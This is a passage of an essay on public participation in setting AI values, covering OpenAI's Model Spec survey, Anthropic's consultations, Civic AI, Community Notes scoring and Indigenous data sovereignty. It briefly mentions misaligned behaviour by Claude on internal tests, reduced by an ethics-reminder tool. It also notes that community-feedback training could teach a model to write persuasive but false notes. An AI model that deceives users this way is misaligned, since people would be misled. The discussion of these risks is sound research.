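Staff then reviewed the proposals, weighing the public's preferences against safety policy, planned product changes and practical constraints. They adopted some proposals, deferred others and set some aside because of principle or feasibility. OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that rank higher in its chain of command. The public therefore has the most influence over defaults that users can already override and the least over hard rules.

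OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a commercial summary of the study, gives examples. OpenAI adopted a change clarifying that the model may write political content for a broad audience about any politician or party, as long as the content doesn't exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted political content tailored more closely to its audience, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but postponed the change until it had better safeguards.

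OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an erotic "adult mode" for ChatGPT in October 2025, and the company delayed it twice. In March 2026 it shelved the plan indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The objectors may well have been right, but they could defeat a policy that the chief executive and many of the survey's participants had supported. The participants had no way to stop a policy they disliked.

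OpenAI did not show the final proposals to the participants, so it does not know whether they would have recognised their own views in them. Adopted changes may also take time to reach users. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training can lag behind the text.

In a follow-up reported in *CoVal*, the company's researchers (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the criteria from the first study could predict how people would rank new answers. They recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 newcomers from 31 countries, and used 140 of the prompts. When two answers had different scores on the criteria, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the participants' combined ranking more often, on about three-quarters of the pairs. The criteria evidently capture part of what people want from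 an answer to a particular prompt, but the follow-up did not ask anyone to approve the new wording of the Spec.

It also shows how cultural perspectives can be lost in a summary. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. One criterion for the response was to avoid moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include the Islamic context that explains why people there accept the practice. The researchers condensed the criteria for each prompt into a list of at most four that did not conflict. For this prompt, they kept a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality but left out the Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the condensed lists often reflect the dominant perspectives among the people surveyed. They also published the full lists, which include the omitted criteria.

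### Anthropic's meetings with religious and cross-cultural groups

In 2026 Anthropic tried consulting fewer people in longer conversations. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes the company's meetings with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Such people may have spent decades on questions that a survey participant considers for a minute, such as what a family may keep from a dying relative. The company hopes the conversations "might inform" the values it trains Claude to hold, the behaviours it tests and Claude's constitution. It plans to meet legal scholars, psychologists, writers and civic institutions next.

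Anthropic still decides what to do with the advice. It doesn't describe any vote or any duty to answer the groups' recommendations. It also says it doesn't want to align Claude with any one tradition's worldview and mainly hopes to learn how good character forms. So a priest who thinks Claude gives bad advice about mourning might find Anthropic more interested in how his church teaches patience.

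Anthropic reports one concrete result from the meetings. After some scholars of neuroscience and character formation discussed how a mentor can serve as an external conscience, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude a tool it could call mid-task for a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude tended to use it just before consequential actions, and when the researchers built the tool into its decision-making, misaligned behaviour fell markedly on several internal tests. They don't yet know how much of this came from the reminder and how much from the pause. The meetings have therefore already influenced how Anthropic experiments with Claude, but the tool strengthens whatever commitments the company has written down, including any that the groups would dispute.

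### Whether agreement amounts to consent

The participants in OpenAI's survey mostly preferred the answers that the ranker rated as more consistent with the Spec. This doesn't show that they consented to the Spec, because OpenAI did not ask them to read it and a preference for one answer is compatible with many different rules. Suppose a mother in the clinic's region prefers the answer that tells her daughter to bring a relative to the appointment. She may believe that families should make medical decisions together, or she may only think that a frightened patient needs company. Only the first belief would support a rule about deferring to elders. Her written explanation might show which belief she holds, but OpenAI admits that deriving a general rule from comments on one conversation "is not an exact science".

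The company also chose the prompts, and participants could rank only the answers they were shown. Like the mothers in Arnstein's playground surveys, someone comparing four chatbot replies about a cancer diagnosis has little opportunity to ask for an option nobody has mentioned, such as having a nurse break the news.

An 80% average can also hide a community that often disagrees. If one community made up 5% of participants and agreed with the ranker only half the time, the average would still be 80% as long as everyone else agreed about 82% of the time. OpenAI says that disagreements among participants reveal cultural divides where no single default will satisfy everyone, and it leaves them for future research.

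Collective Constitutional AI had almost the opposite weakness, because its participants voted on general principles without seeing how a model would behave under them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree about how to apply it, and say they could have shown participants examples of a model's behaviour. At the clinic, for example, nearly everyone would vote for a respectful chatbot, but households would disagree about whether respect means telling the patient the truth or telling her eldest son first.

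A developer could combine the two methods by showing people a proposed rule together with the answers it would produce, including some they might not like, and asking whether they accept it. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own study, saying that to be sure of a proposed change, it would have to go back and ask people about the change and its effects on the model. Such a survey would take longer and might produce less agreement, but the agreement would be better evidence that people accept the rule.

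OpenAI has a reasonable argument for making the final decision itself. People who rank answers to a single prompt have little reason to consider what would happen if millions of users made the same request. A political message written for one undecided voter may be harmless, but a system that writes a different one for every voter could do great harm. Participants who judged erotica did not have to weigh it against children's safety. Somebody has to consider these risks, and the developer usually knows more than anyone else about how people misuse its product. But this is a better argument for expert review than for review by the company alone, since the company also earns money from the product. OpenAI recognises that a heavily automated process may not be legitimate enough, because people find the automated parts hard to interpret.

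OpenAI has also raised the possibility of offering several sets of defaults, each reflecting a different value system. That might help the clinic more than another worldwide average would. A family could use a chatbot whose default behavior was closer to their own manners without anyone having to retrain the model. OpenAI would still decide which value systems got their own defaults and who spoke for each one.

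### How much power each process transferred

Aviv Ovadya and colleagues have proposed a scale called Democracy Levels for comparing exercises like these. It resembles Arnstein's ladder in some ways, but they designed it with AI companies in mind. It grades each area of decision-making separately, by how much authority has passed from the organisation to a democratic process. At the bottom, the organisation decides alone. Somewhat higher, a public process informs the organisation's decision. Higher still, the public's decision binds the organisation, and towards the top the organisation no longer controls when the process runs or what it covers. A company could therefore score well on how its chatbot discusses religion and score zero on how it decides which products to launch.

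Collective Constitutional AI is hard to place on this scale. Within the experiment, the votes were nearly binding, because the team took the highest-scoring statements whether or not Anthropic liked them. But the organisers chose the participants, the moderation rules and the cutoff, and the resulting constitution governed an experimental model, while Claude continued to rely on the one Anthropic's employees had curated. OpenAI's participants had weaker influence over a more important outcome, since their preferences could change the rules for models the public uses, but only if OpenAI's staff approved each change. Anthropic's meetings rank lowest of the three, because the company invited the groups and has not said how it will respond to their recommendations.

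OpenAI could move up the scale without giving up its safety rules. It could promise in advance that if a change to a default wins a stated level of support across all the main groups of participants, it will either adopt the change or publish its reason for refusing. It could also let participants choose some of the prompts and vote on the final wording. A community would then know beforehand what effect its answers could have, and it could hold OpenAI to the promise.

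Even a binding vote would go out of date if it were not repeated. The prompts in OpenAI's study were based on the February 2025 edition of the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record another revision on August 18, 2026, which clarified, among other things, how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises. The process OpenAI has described does not require it to consult the public before such revisions.

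## The case for lasting community authority

Advocates of community authority want the people who live with a system to be able to block changes to it for as long as it runs. At the clinic, for example, a council of patients and relatives could refuse any major change to the chatbot. The people who answered OpenAI's survey have no such power over its Model Spec.

Advocates make three separate arguments for this. Only one of them, taken alone, supports a veto.

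### Consent to a system that keeps changing

The families might approve the chatbot in January after reading 50 sample answers. By September, the clinic might be using a newer version to decide which patients a nurse should call first, a use the families never agreed to. In *Participatory AI*, Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025) argue that nobody can finalise the design of such a system in advance, so the people it affects should help to monitor and adapt it. They draw on projects from the 1970s in which Scandinavian trade unions and researchers gave workers a say in how employers automated their jobs.

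According to *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system’s entire lifecycle*, even highly participatory projects often dissolve at launch, and control returns to whoever built or commissioned the system. The early consultation can then do harm, because the operator can cite it to justify changes that nobody discussed.

The argument is weaker where the operator controls the pace of change, as a clinic with its own copy of the model does, although the clinic's patients and their customs will still change. The argument also shows only that an old answer is out of date, not that the clinic needed the families' permission in the first place. If the clinic needed only their opinion, it could repeat the survey before each update and still make every decision itself.

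### Failures that the makers cannot see

Developers mostly judge a model by its average performance, which can hide poor results for a small community, just as the average in OpenAI's survey could. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, add that people who assemble training data often filter out examples that raters disagree on, and so discard the cases where values conflict. They wrote 91 prompts involving conflicting aims, disagreement among legitimate stakeholders, or missing information, and gave them to four models. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses recognised the difficulty and handled it suitably, or 27.2% counting partial successes. The team designed the prompts to demonstrate a gap in testing, so the percentages don't show how often models fail in ordinary use.

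People at the clinic can see some of what the average leaves out. A nurse may notice that relatives have stopped coming to appointments, or a daughter may realise that her mother reads the chat on their shared phone. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), a guide for government staff, recommends talking to the people a system is likely to affect before adopting it, because they can uncover false assumptions in its design. They have much more evidence to draw on once the system is in use.

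But people cannot always see the failures that harm them. A welfare applicant in Amsterdam whom Smart Check wrongly flagged could see one bad decision, but only a comparison of many cases could show that the model wrongly flagged women more often. A system therefore needs statistics as well as local knowledge. The families could also pass on what they know without having any power. Advocates reply that people stop reporting faults when nothing comes of it, which is a good reason to make the clinic respond but not a sufficient reason to give families a veto.

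### Permission to rule

The remaining argument is that people have standing in decisions that affect their lives, whether or not their input improves those decisions. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister and now its cyber ambassador, and Caroline Green of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI make this argument in their Civic AI project. In their replies to common objections, they use it to respond to the case of an AI that could correct errors and weigh people's preferences faster and more reliably than any democracy. Such a system could replace democracy if results were democracy's only justification.

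Tang and Green are concerned with what the people in charge have a right to do, whereas the more common claim is that participation builds trust. Data & Society (2023) says that public participation makes decisions more legitimate because people trust processes they understand and influence. A skilful publicity campaign might win the same trust, but it could not give the people in charge the right to act.

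The argument applies only where a system has real power over people, such as welfare applicants or patients whose only clinic uses a chatbot to decide whom the nurse should call. It does not apply to someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe and can easily use another.

A critic could reply that Amsterdam's voters had already authorised the city to check welfare applications, and ask why applicants should get a second vote. Advocates would say that most voters risk nothing by approving a check they will never face. But taxpayers have a stake too, and if the people being investigated could veto fraud checks, there might be none at all. A veto for applicants is easier to defend if it covers how the city uses a model but not whether the city investigates anyone.

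A community can also permit something that some of its members have not agreed to. The clinic's council, for example, might vote to tell mothers when their daughters ask about contraception. Tang and Green hold that no vote may override certain basic rights, so a court or some other outside body has to protect those rights against the council. With that limit, the argument does support binding power for people who cannot leave.

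### Civic AI

In *6-Pack of Care*, Tang and Green propose building many small systems that a community can "own, inspect, correct, and switch off". They call each one a Kami, after the Shinto spirits that watch over particular places. A Kami would serve one setting, such as a care home, a classroom or a local council, and would shut down when its job was done.

The "6-pack" is a set of principles based on the work of Joan Tronto, a political theorist who treats care as a public responsibility. The principles cover noticing what people need, naming who must respond, checking that the help works, letting recipients contest it, cooperating with other communities, and keeping each system local and temporary. Tang and Green say such a principle is decoration unless it changes who can object, who must answer or what happens after a failure.

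In *AI Alignment Cannot Be Top-Down* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Tang compares AI developers to the social media companies of the 2010s, whose staff wrote global rules and enforced them from headquarters. Facebook's systems failed to stop Myanmar's military from spreading disinformation that fuelled attacks on the Rohingya. Tang argues that no small group can foresee what every society will need, so alignment has to come from many local judgments.

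Tang and Green present Civic AI as a complement to work on the most advanced models and say it cannot solve the problem of controlling those models from inside. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* calls existing alignment methods "indispensable", particularly for technical safeguards, and describes the new framework as unfinished. Elmqvist and colleagues similarly accept that no community process can realistically overcome the cost and scale of training a foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others build on), so they concentrate on the systems built on top.

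This makes the proposal more practical but leaves much outside the community's control. The clinic's Kami would probably run on a foreign company's weights, and so keep any values that are hard to change after the original training. The council could switch off the clinic's chatbot but not the commercial one on a patient's phone. As Tang and Green acknowledge, small size does not guarantee local control either, since a clinic director could run a very small system without consulting anyone.

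### Commons governance in Malawi and Kalinga

Some advocates take their model from the economist Elinor Ostrom, who won a Nobel Prize for showing that communities can successfully manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Ostrom and Charlotte Hess later applied the idea to knowledge. The OECD essay describes an AI commons as a system whose community owns the resource, makes the rules for using and developing it, shares in the benefits, and keeps governing it for as long as it operates. In a data trust, by contrast, the community hands its authority to trustees who act on its behalf.

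The comparison with a fishery is imperfect because copying a recording or a model, unlike catching a fish, leaves it available to others. But a community's willingness to keep contributing can run out, and a company can turn shared knowledge into a product that it alone controls.

The Malawi Voice Data Commons is an attempt to put this into practice. Researchers at New York University and their local partners are developing a service that would let people call a toll-free number and report emergencies in their own languages. They are fine-tuning Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on new recordings in Chichewa. In their design, community councils oversee how the project handles data, when it updates the model and where it deploys the service.

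Portulans Institute's *Introducing the Malawi Voice Data Commons* (2026) describes monthly committees, led by traditional authorities, that include women's leaders, young people, religious leaders and educators. Communities can ask for their data to be deleted at any time. By 2027, Malawian universities are supposed to own and run the equipment and the government is supposed to pay the running costs, while communities keep control of governance. The committees would then depend on the universities and the government to carry out decisions that either might dislike. Local leaders may also have interests of their own, since the service is meant to take reports about corruption and land disputes.

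The project has not yet produced evidence that this arrangement works. NYU Steinhardt's *Data Commons* describes a $100,000 award for a pilot and refers to community control as planned. Portulans Institute says the service cuts emergency response times from 72 hours to 6. The six-hour figure can only be a target or a forecast, because participants at a workshop on June 29, 2026, were still deciding which kinds of emergency to include, and University of Malawi's *UNIMA Joins Global Partners to Develop AI-Powered Emergency Reporting Platform* (2026) describes what the service will do "once operational".

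In the Philippines, the New York University team is working with Kalinga State University on an Indigenous Knowledge Data Collaborative, which is meant to let communities control how others digitise and use their traditional knowledge. The collaborative draws on the CARE principles, a set of standards for Indigenous data. The OECD essay, written by a member of the team, reports no results from Kalinga and calls the work in both countries "early-stage experiments".

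### How a community could use its authority

Advocates have described mechanisms for community authority at nearly every stage of a system's life. At the clinic, these would first apply when the contractor proposed a new version of the chatbot. Families and nurses would already have written test questions in plain words and described the kinds of answers they would accept, and a technical partner would have turned these into automatic tests. The contractor could not install a version that failed. Civic AI proposes a public registry of such tests, similar to Wikipedia, where anyone could draft one and developers would have to adopt it or explain why not. A contractor could train a model to pass questions it had already seen, so the families would have to keep adding new ones.

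A standing council would then vote on the update. In Civic AI's version, the council combines community members with legal and subject experts. It can pause or veto high-impact changes, and it must publish its reasons and declare conflicts of interest. Its budget is protected so that the clinic can't cut its funding after an unwelcome vote. Paying members also matters, because otherwise only people who can work unpaid will serve.

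The clinic could convene a citizens' panel, chosen by lot, for broader questions such as whether the chatbot should ever speak to relatives without the patient. Taiwan did this when 447 residents deliberated on scam advertising. A panel can include people who would never stand for a council seat, but it disbands when it has finished, so Civic AI would require the operator to adopt the panel's recommendations or publish a reason for departing from them. This is a stronger duty than OpenAI accepted after its survey, but it does not give the panel governance authority, because the operator can still refuse if it explains why.

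Once the new version is running, patients need a way to challenge it. Civic AI proposes answering urgent appeals about individual cases within 48 hours, ordinary ones within seven days and complex ones within 30, with correction or compensation if the appeal succeeds. For problems with the system itself, the clinic would publish an incident report explaining what went wrong, whom it affected and how staff fixed it, then add a test to stop the same fault from returning. The most serious incidents would pause the chatbot automatically.

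None of this has much effect unless somebody can enforce it. Civic AI's main tool is an "engagement contract", a short public document that sets out what the system is for, who must answer for it, what will stop it and how people will get compensation. The operator sets money aside before launch, and a supplier that breaks its promises loses part of its payment. Civic AI illustrates this with an invented chatbot that handles claims after a flood. The contract requires a pause if denials pass 25% in any district. When they reach 31% in one district, the board stops the system and withdraws the rule responsible, and people whose claims were wrongly refused receive compensation the same day. Emergency payments continue during the pause, which could otherwise hurt the people it is meant to protect.

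Opponents could abuse these powers by flooding the system with appeals or triggering needless pauses. Civic AI suggests limiting the number of appeals and allowing only people with a real connection to the case to trigger a pause. The deposits could also exclude small local groups, so Civic AI suggests letting low-risk projects use shared insurance or automatic pauses instead.

Contracts can bind the clinic and its contractor, but the foreign developer whose model they downloaded has promised the families nothing. If the developer stops releasing new versions, the council has no one to hold to account.

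### How Community Notes scores agreement

Councils and panels need a way to combine the judgments of people who disagree. Tang's favourite example is Community Notes, in which volunteers on the social network X write short notes to correct or explain misleading posts. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it only if people with different viewpoints find it helpful. Researchers call this bridging-based ranking.

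A rating counts as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The scoring rule tries to predict each rating from four parts:

*predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)*

Here μ is raters' overall tendency to call notes helpful, and *i(rater)* is how generous this rater is. The two *f* values place the rater and the note on a single axis of viewpoints. Their product is positive when they have the same sign and negative when they have opposite signs. *i(note)* is the note's helpfulness after accounting for the other terms. In *Birdwatch* (2022), named after an earlier version of the system, a note counts as helpful if *i(note)* is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is at most −0.08. Notes in between need more ratings.

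The program searches for the values that best reproduce the ratings, with a penalty for large values, and uses no information about anyone's politics. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports penalty weights of 0.15 for the *i* values and 0.03 for the *f* values. Because the penalty is heavier on the *i* values, the program attributes a note's support to shared viewpoint where possible.

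This invented example has 80 raters at +1 on the axis and 20 at −1. All are equally generous, so *i(rater)* is 0. It sets the general tendency μ to 0.2 and leaves out the penalties.

| | Helpful, larger side | Helpful, smaller side | Helpful, all 100 raters | *f(note)* | *i(note)* | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 74% | 0.4 | 0.3 | No |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

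For Note A, the larger side's ratings give 0.2 + *i* + *f* = 0.9, and the smaller side's give 0.2 + *i* − *f* = 0.1. Adding the two equations gives *i* = 0.3, which is below the bar. Note B gets the same support from both sides, so *f* is 0 and *i* is 0.5. Note A is more popular overall, but the rule attributes much of its support to viewpoint. If the larger side had 800 members instead of 80, Note A would still score 0.3.

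In the real system, the penalties also make the number of ratings matter. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that every note in effect starts with about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness. By its formula, a note like B, whose score would approach 0.5 as ratings accumulate, would need about 36 real ratings to pass. A note whose score would approach 0.3 would never pass. Further support from its own side can lower its score.

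The rule can miss divisions outside the dimension it measures, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X's official version measures only one. If the clinic's raters divided mainly by religion, the rule could accept as common ground an answer that older people of both religions liked and young women of both disliked. Simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) also raise doubts about how well the scoring withstands biased or dishonest raters.

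### Training models on community ratings

A similar score could be used to train a language model. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), some of whom work on Community Notes at X, call this reinforcement learning from community feedback. They would first train a model to predict how different types of people would rate a new note. They would then combine the simulated ratings to estimate *i(note)*, and reward the language model for writing notes with a higher estimate. Ordinary preference training often pools everyone's choices, whereas this method keeps track of who tends to disagree with whom. People would still decide which notes appeared.

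Li and colleagues designed the method for notes on social media, and Tang wants to use it for local assistants as well. At the clinic, elders might rate "Bring your eldest son" highly, while young patients might prefer "Come alone". Training could steer the chatbot towards asking, "Would you like someone with you when you hear the results?"

Li and colleagues recognise that the method could teach a model to write persuasive but false notes, or to settle into a bland style that offends nobody. They suggest countering the blandness by also rewarding new approaches, but that would not help where no middle position exists. For example, a daughter who asks whether the clinic will tell her mother about her visit needs a yes or a no, and a soothing reply that both of them rated well could harm her.

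The ratings also give the community less power than they may seem to. Volunteers decide which notes pass, but X wrote the rule and can change it. Patients who rated answers for the clinic would be in the same position unless their council controlled the choice of raters and the scoring formula.

### Cost, delay and coherence

Lasting authority is expensive. In Malawi, travel, translation and payments to participants cost more than a typical AI development budget, according to the OECD essay. Even a council of 12 people, each paid $50 for a monthly meeting, would cost the clinic $7,200 a year, far more than the computing for the Singaporean speech recogniser Polyglot-Lion. The essay calls such spending an investment, because people may reject or abandon a system they had no part in. Civic AI adds that the public already pays for the damage done by badly governed AI, and that governments could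 attach conditions to systems they are buying anyway. Neither gives figures comparing the costs with the savings. The case for spending is plausible for a welfare system that affects thousands of people, but a clinic short of nurses might do more good by spending the money on nursing.

Councils are also slow, and some faults need fixing the same day. Civic AI proposes two lanes. The community deliberates slowly about the limits, such as which rights the system must respect and what should trigger a pause, and staff can act within those limits without a new vote. If the chatbot gave a dangerous dose for a children's medicine, the clinic would correct it immediately and the council would review the change later. This works only if the clinic cannot decide alone which changes are urgent, since it could describe an unpopular update as a safety fix. The council would therefore need the power to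 reverse changes wrongly treated as urgent.

The objection about coherence is harder to answer. If every community sets its own rules, a patient who moves between two clinics may get conflicting advice, and nobody may be responsible for problems that span communities. Tang would reply that one set of values for everyone was never a realistic aim. Civic AI proposes common minimum rights and shared technical standards, and it argues that many separate systems are safer than one because a single failure cannot spread to them all. That claim is doubtful if most of the systems run on the same few base models. Civic AI also concedes that it has not settled who decides what counts as local, or who has the authority to escalate a dispute.

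## The case for community ownership of language and cultural data

A council can govern a chatbot only after someone has built it. Advocates of community ownership want communities to have control earlier, over the recordings, stories and texts that developers use for training. Suppose the clinic's contractor records 200 elders talking about illness, childbirth and death, so that the chatbot can understand spoken questions. In one recording, a healer may describe a remedy that she teaches only to her apprentices. People who favour openness would tell the clinic to publish the recordings for others to build on, but the clinic could not recall the copies once strangers had downloaded them.

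Advocates of community ownership also object to who profits. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, points out that open licences offer the same terms to a researcher in Nairobi and to a multinational company, though only the company has the computers, staff and capital to turn recordings into a product quickly. The company can also combine the recordings with its other data, so its product may be better than anything local developers could make from the recordings alone, and may reach local customers first. The families of the elders who were recorded could end up paying for a service built on the elders' voices. Even if the families find the service useful, advocates think they should decide whether anyone builds it and should share in the gains.

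### Indigenous data sovereignty and the CARE principles

These complaints are especially serious for peoples who have already lost land and languages to outsiders. "Data is like our land and natural resources," the Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru told the news site Context, in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages*. Indigenous data sovereignty is the principle that a people has a collective right to control its data. Privacy law mostly protects individuals, so it helps a singer who was recorded without her consent, but it does little for a clan if she agreed to be recorded singing its ceremonial song.

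Under a set of Māori principles from 2018, reproduced in the Open University's *Cultural Case Study*, Māori decide which of their data is *tapu* (restricted) and which is *noa* (open). Under these principles, people should also store Māori data in New Zealand whenever possible, and collective rights will sometimes prevail over an individual's.

The best-known international standard is CARE, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance developed in 2019 to fill gaps in existing data standards, according to *IKTRACE* (2026). It has four parts:

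- Collective benefit: the people whom the data comes from should gain from its use.
- Authority to control: those people should govern who may use the data, and how.
- Responsibility: anyone who works with the data should be able to show how the work supports them.
- Ethics: their rights and wellbeing should come first from collection to reuse.

Open-data standards mostly concern the data itself, such as whether strangers can find, read and reuse it. A well-documented archive of the clinic's recordings, free for anyone to download, would meet these standards but could still fail CARE's "authority to control" principle if nobody had asked the elders. Open-data norms also expect a reason from whoever wants to withhold data, while CARE expects one from whoever wants to use it.

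*From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) describes CARE as a complement to OCAP, the ownership, control, access and possession principles of Canada's First Nations Information Governance Centre. Possession is the most practical of the four, because a community that holds the only copy can refuse a request without going to court. Some Native American thinkers extend the claim beyond data. In a talk to investors, reported in the Tallgrass Institute's *From Tribal Digital Sovereignty to Values-Aligned Due Diligence*, Traci Morris of the Tribal Nations Policy Institute uses "Tribal digital sovereignty" to mean a nation's right to govern its models, code, contracts and data centres as well. She adds that the 575 federally recognised tribes could each take a different approach to AI.

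### Free, prior and informed consent

The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007, gives these claims a basis in international law. Under Article 31, Indigenous peoples have the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, including oral traditions and literatures, and their intellectual property over it. Article 11 requires governments to provide redress for cultural and intellectual property taken without Indigenous peoples' free, prior and informed consent.

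Consent is free if nobody coerces or manipulates the people giving it, prior if they give it before the work starts, and informed if they understand what the work involves. It is also collective, so a people gives it through its own institutions. At the clinic, 200 signed forms would not be enough if custom gave a council of elders authority over the healers' knowledge. A company that scrapes recordings from the web to train a model has sought no such consent, even if each speaker was happy for the public to listen.

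A statement delivered at the United Nations applies consent and data sovereignty to how AI is developed and governed. However, the Declaration is not a treaty, and its duties fall on governments, so a community cannot sue an AI company under it. It is also harder to say who must consent to the use of a language than to a mine. IsiXhosa has about eight million native speakers in South Africa, and no single body can obviously say yes or no for them all.

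### Te Hiku Media

The best-known attempt to act on these ideas comes from Te Hiku Media, a radio station and media organisation owned by five *iwi* (tribes) and based in Kaitaia, in the far north of New Zealand. Its own history, *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, traces its collection to radio interviews with elders who were native speakers and to tape recorders that staff set up at community meetings. In 2014 it opened an online archive that could reach the 84% of the tribes' members who live outside the region, and by 2017 it had begun digitising thousands of hours of audio.

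Transcribing the archive by hand was slow, so Te Hiku decided to teach a computer to do it. Staff first explained the project to elders and invited them to the station to read phrases aloud. They soon found they needed many more voices, including children and second-language learners, and launched a public campaign called Kōrero Māori ("Speak Māori"). In ten days, more than 2,500 people signed up and read over 200,000 phrases, producing more than 300 hours of speech, according to NVIDIA's *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language*. Under the contributors' licence, their voices could be used only for the benefit of Māori.

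Te Hiku used the recordings to build Kaituhi, an automatic transcription tool, and later Rongo, an app for practising pronunciation. Te Hiku's speech recogniser is 92% accurate on Māori and 82% on speech that mixes Māori and English, according to Telkom University's *maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026), a copy of an IEEE Spectrum article. If these figures count words, as is usual, the recogniser gets about one word in 12 wrong in Māori and more than one in six in mixed speech. That is accurate enough to make an archive searchable, but someone would still have to correct a transcript before publishing it.

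Companies then offered to commercialise the data, and Te Hiku turned them down. Gazibara's *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* quotes a staff member who recalled that the authorities had beaten the language out of his grandparents' generation, "and now they want to sell our language back to us as a service". Te Hiku also says that most Indigenous people lack the resources to benefit from open-source technology, so publishing the data would mainly help competitors who have them.

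Te Hiku Media's Kaitiakitanga licence takes its name from the Māori word for guardianship. Te Hiku describes itself as the data's guardian rather than its owner. People who want to use the data must ask Te Hiku, which decides according to *tikanga*, or Māori custom, and any benefit must go back to the source. Te Hiku's terms for its transcription tool, Kaituhi, forbid using it to build other Māori datasets or language models. Otherwise a company could transcribe thousands of hours of recordings with Kaituhi and train a rival on the results. Organisations that upload recordings to Kaituhi remain the guardians of those recordings, but with Rongo, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of users' recordings and may train its own models on them.

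The licence requires a good deal of trust from contributors. It states the values that will guide decisions but not which requests will succeed, and Te Hiku describes it as a "living license" that Te Hiku will change as it sees fit. Few people would accept such terms from a technology company, but Te Hiku's contributors did, probably because the station had served them for decades and their own tribes control it.

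### Māori speech in OpenAI's Whisper

In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser that anyone could download. OpenAI had trained it on recordings from the web that ran to 680,000 hours in total. Māori speech made up 1,381 of those hours, more than four times as much as Te Hiku gathered in its campaign. Te Hiku's team asked where the recordings came from, who gave OpenAI access to them, and who gave it the right to make something from them and open-source it (quoted in Willison, 2023, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*). OpenAI's paper did not identify the sources, and the company did not respond when Context asked for comment.

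Whisper provided the kind of benefit that supporters of open models describe. Te Hiku's engineers were at first excited by the chance to fine-tune it into a bilingual model, and the Malawi Voice Data Commons, which promises communities control over their own recordings, is building on it. But Te Hiku also saw that a government could fine-tune the same model to eavesdrop on an Indigenous group, and that companies could use it to sell services in Māori, which Te Hiku believes only Māori should do.

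Free release also makes it hard to undo the original taking of data. In *Māori language governance & removal*, a post on Hugging Face, the user mmitchell proposed that OpenAI work with Māori to settle how it could use their data, and release Whisper again without Māori in its training set. The post appeared on the page of an English-only version, and a reply pointed to the multilingual one. Even if OpenAI had agreed, everyone who had already downloaded Whisper would have kept the old copy.

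Te Hiku's chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, also criticises the quality of such tools. He told Scoop (2024) that OpenAI and Google would not release tools with such bad pronunciation if proficient Māori speakers had been involved. That complaint may not last, since ChatGPT now answers fluently in the standard Māori of schools and national television, according to the IEEE Spectrum article (reposted in Pam, 2026, *Māori Text-to-Speech Model Spurns Big Tech's Values*). Better pronunciation would not resolve the objection about consent, and a model that handles the standard language well may still miss how people speak in a particular valley.

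Te Taka Keegan of the University of Waikato has tried to preserve one such way of speaking. He recorded a respected authority on the language reading thousands of sentences, and built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto region that listeners can hardly tell from the real speaker (University of Waikato's *A voice for the future*). If he published the model, anyone could make the speaker appear to say anything, so he has kept it private and is discussing guardianship with the three tribes she belongs to.

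### Licences that depend on the user or the purpose

Te Hiku judges each request separately, which takes staff time and leaves outsiders unsure of the answer. Some African researchers have instead written standard terms that differ by user. *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (Okorie and Omino, 2025) sets out the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence, which requires users in rich countries to give something back. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) sets out terms that charge businesses from outside Africa. The table compares both with a standard open licence, the *Open Data Commons Attribution License*, using the text in ScanCode LicenseDB.

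| | Open Data Commons Attribution | Nwulite Obodo | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research use | Free for anyone | Free for users outside high-income countries; others must first provide a benefit | Free for anyone |
| Commercial use | Free for anyone | Same rule as for research | Needs a separate licence, with no fee for African businesses |
| What users give back | Credit | Credit, plus whatever benefit the data provider names if the user is in a high-income country | Credit, plus a fee from non-African businesses |
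| Adapted versions | Must credit the source | Must credit the source and keep the same licence | Must credit the source and keep the same licence |

Under Nwulite Obodo, the benefit could be money, computing time, training or a role in developing the system. The last is the most relevant to cultural alignment. If the clinic used such a licence, it could share the elders' recordings with a foreign developer on condition that families had a role in testing the next model.

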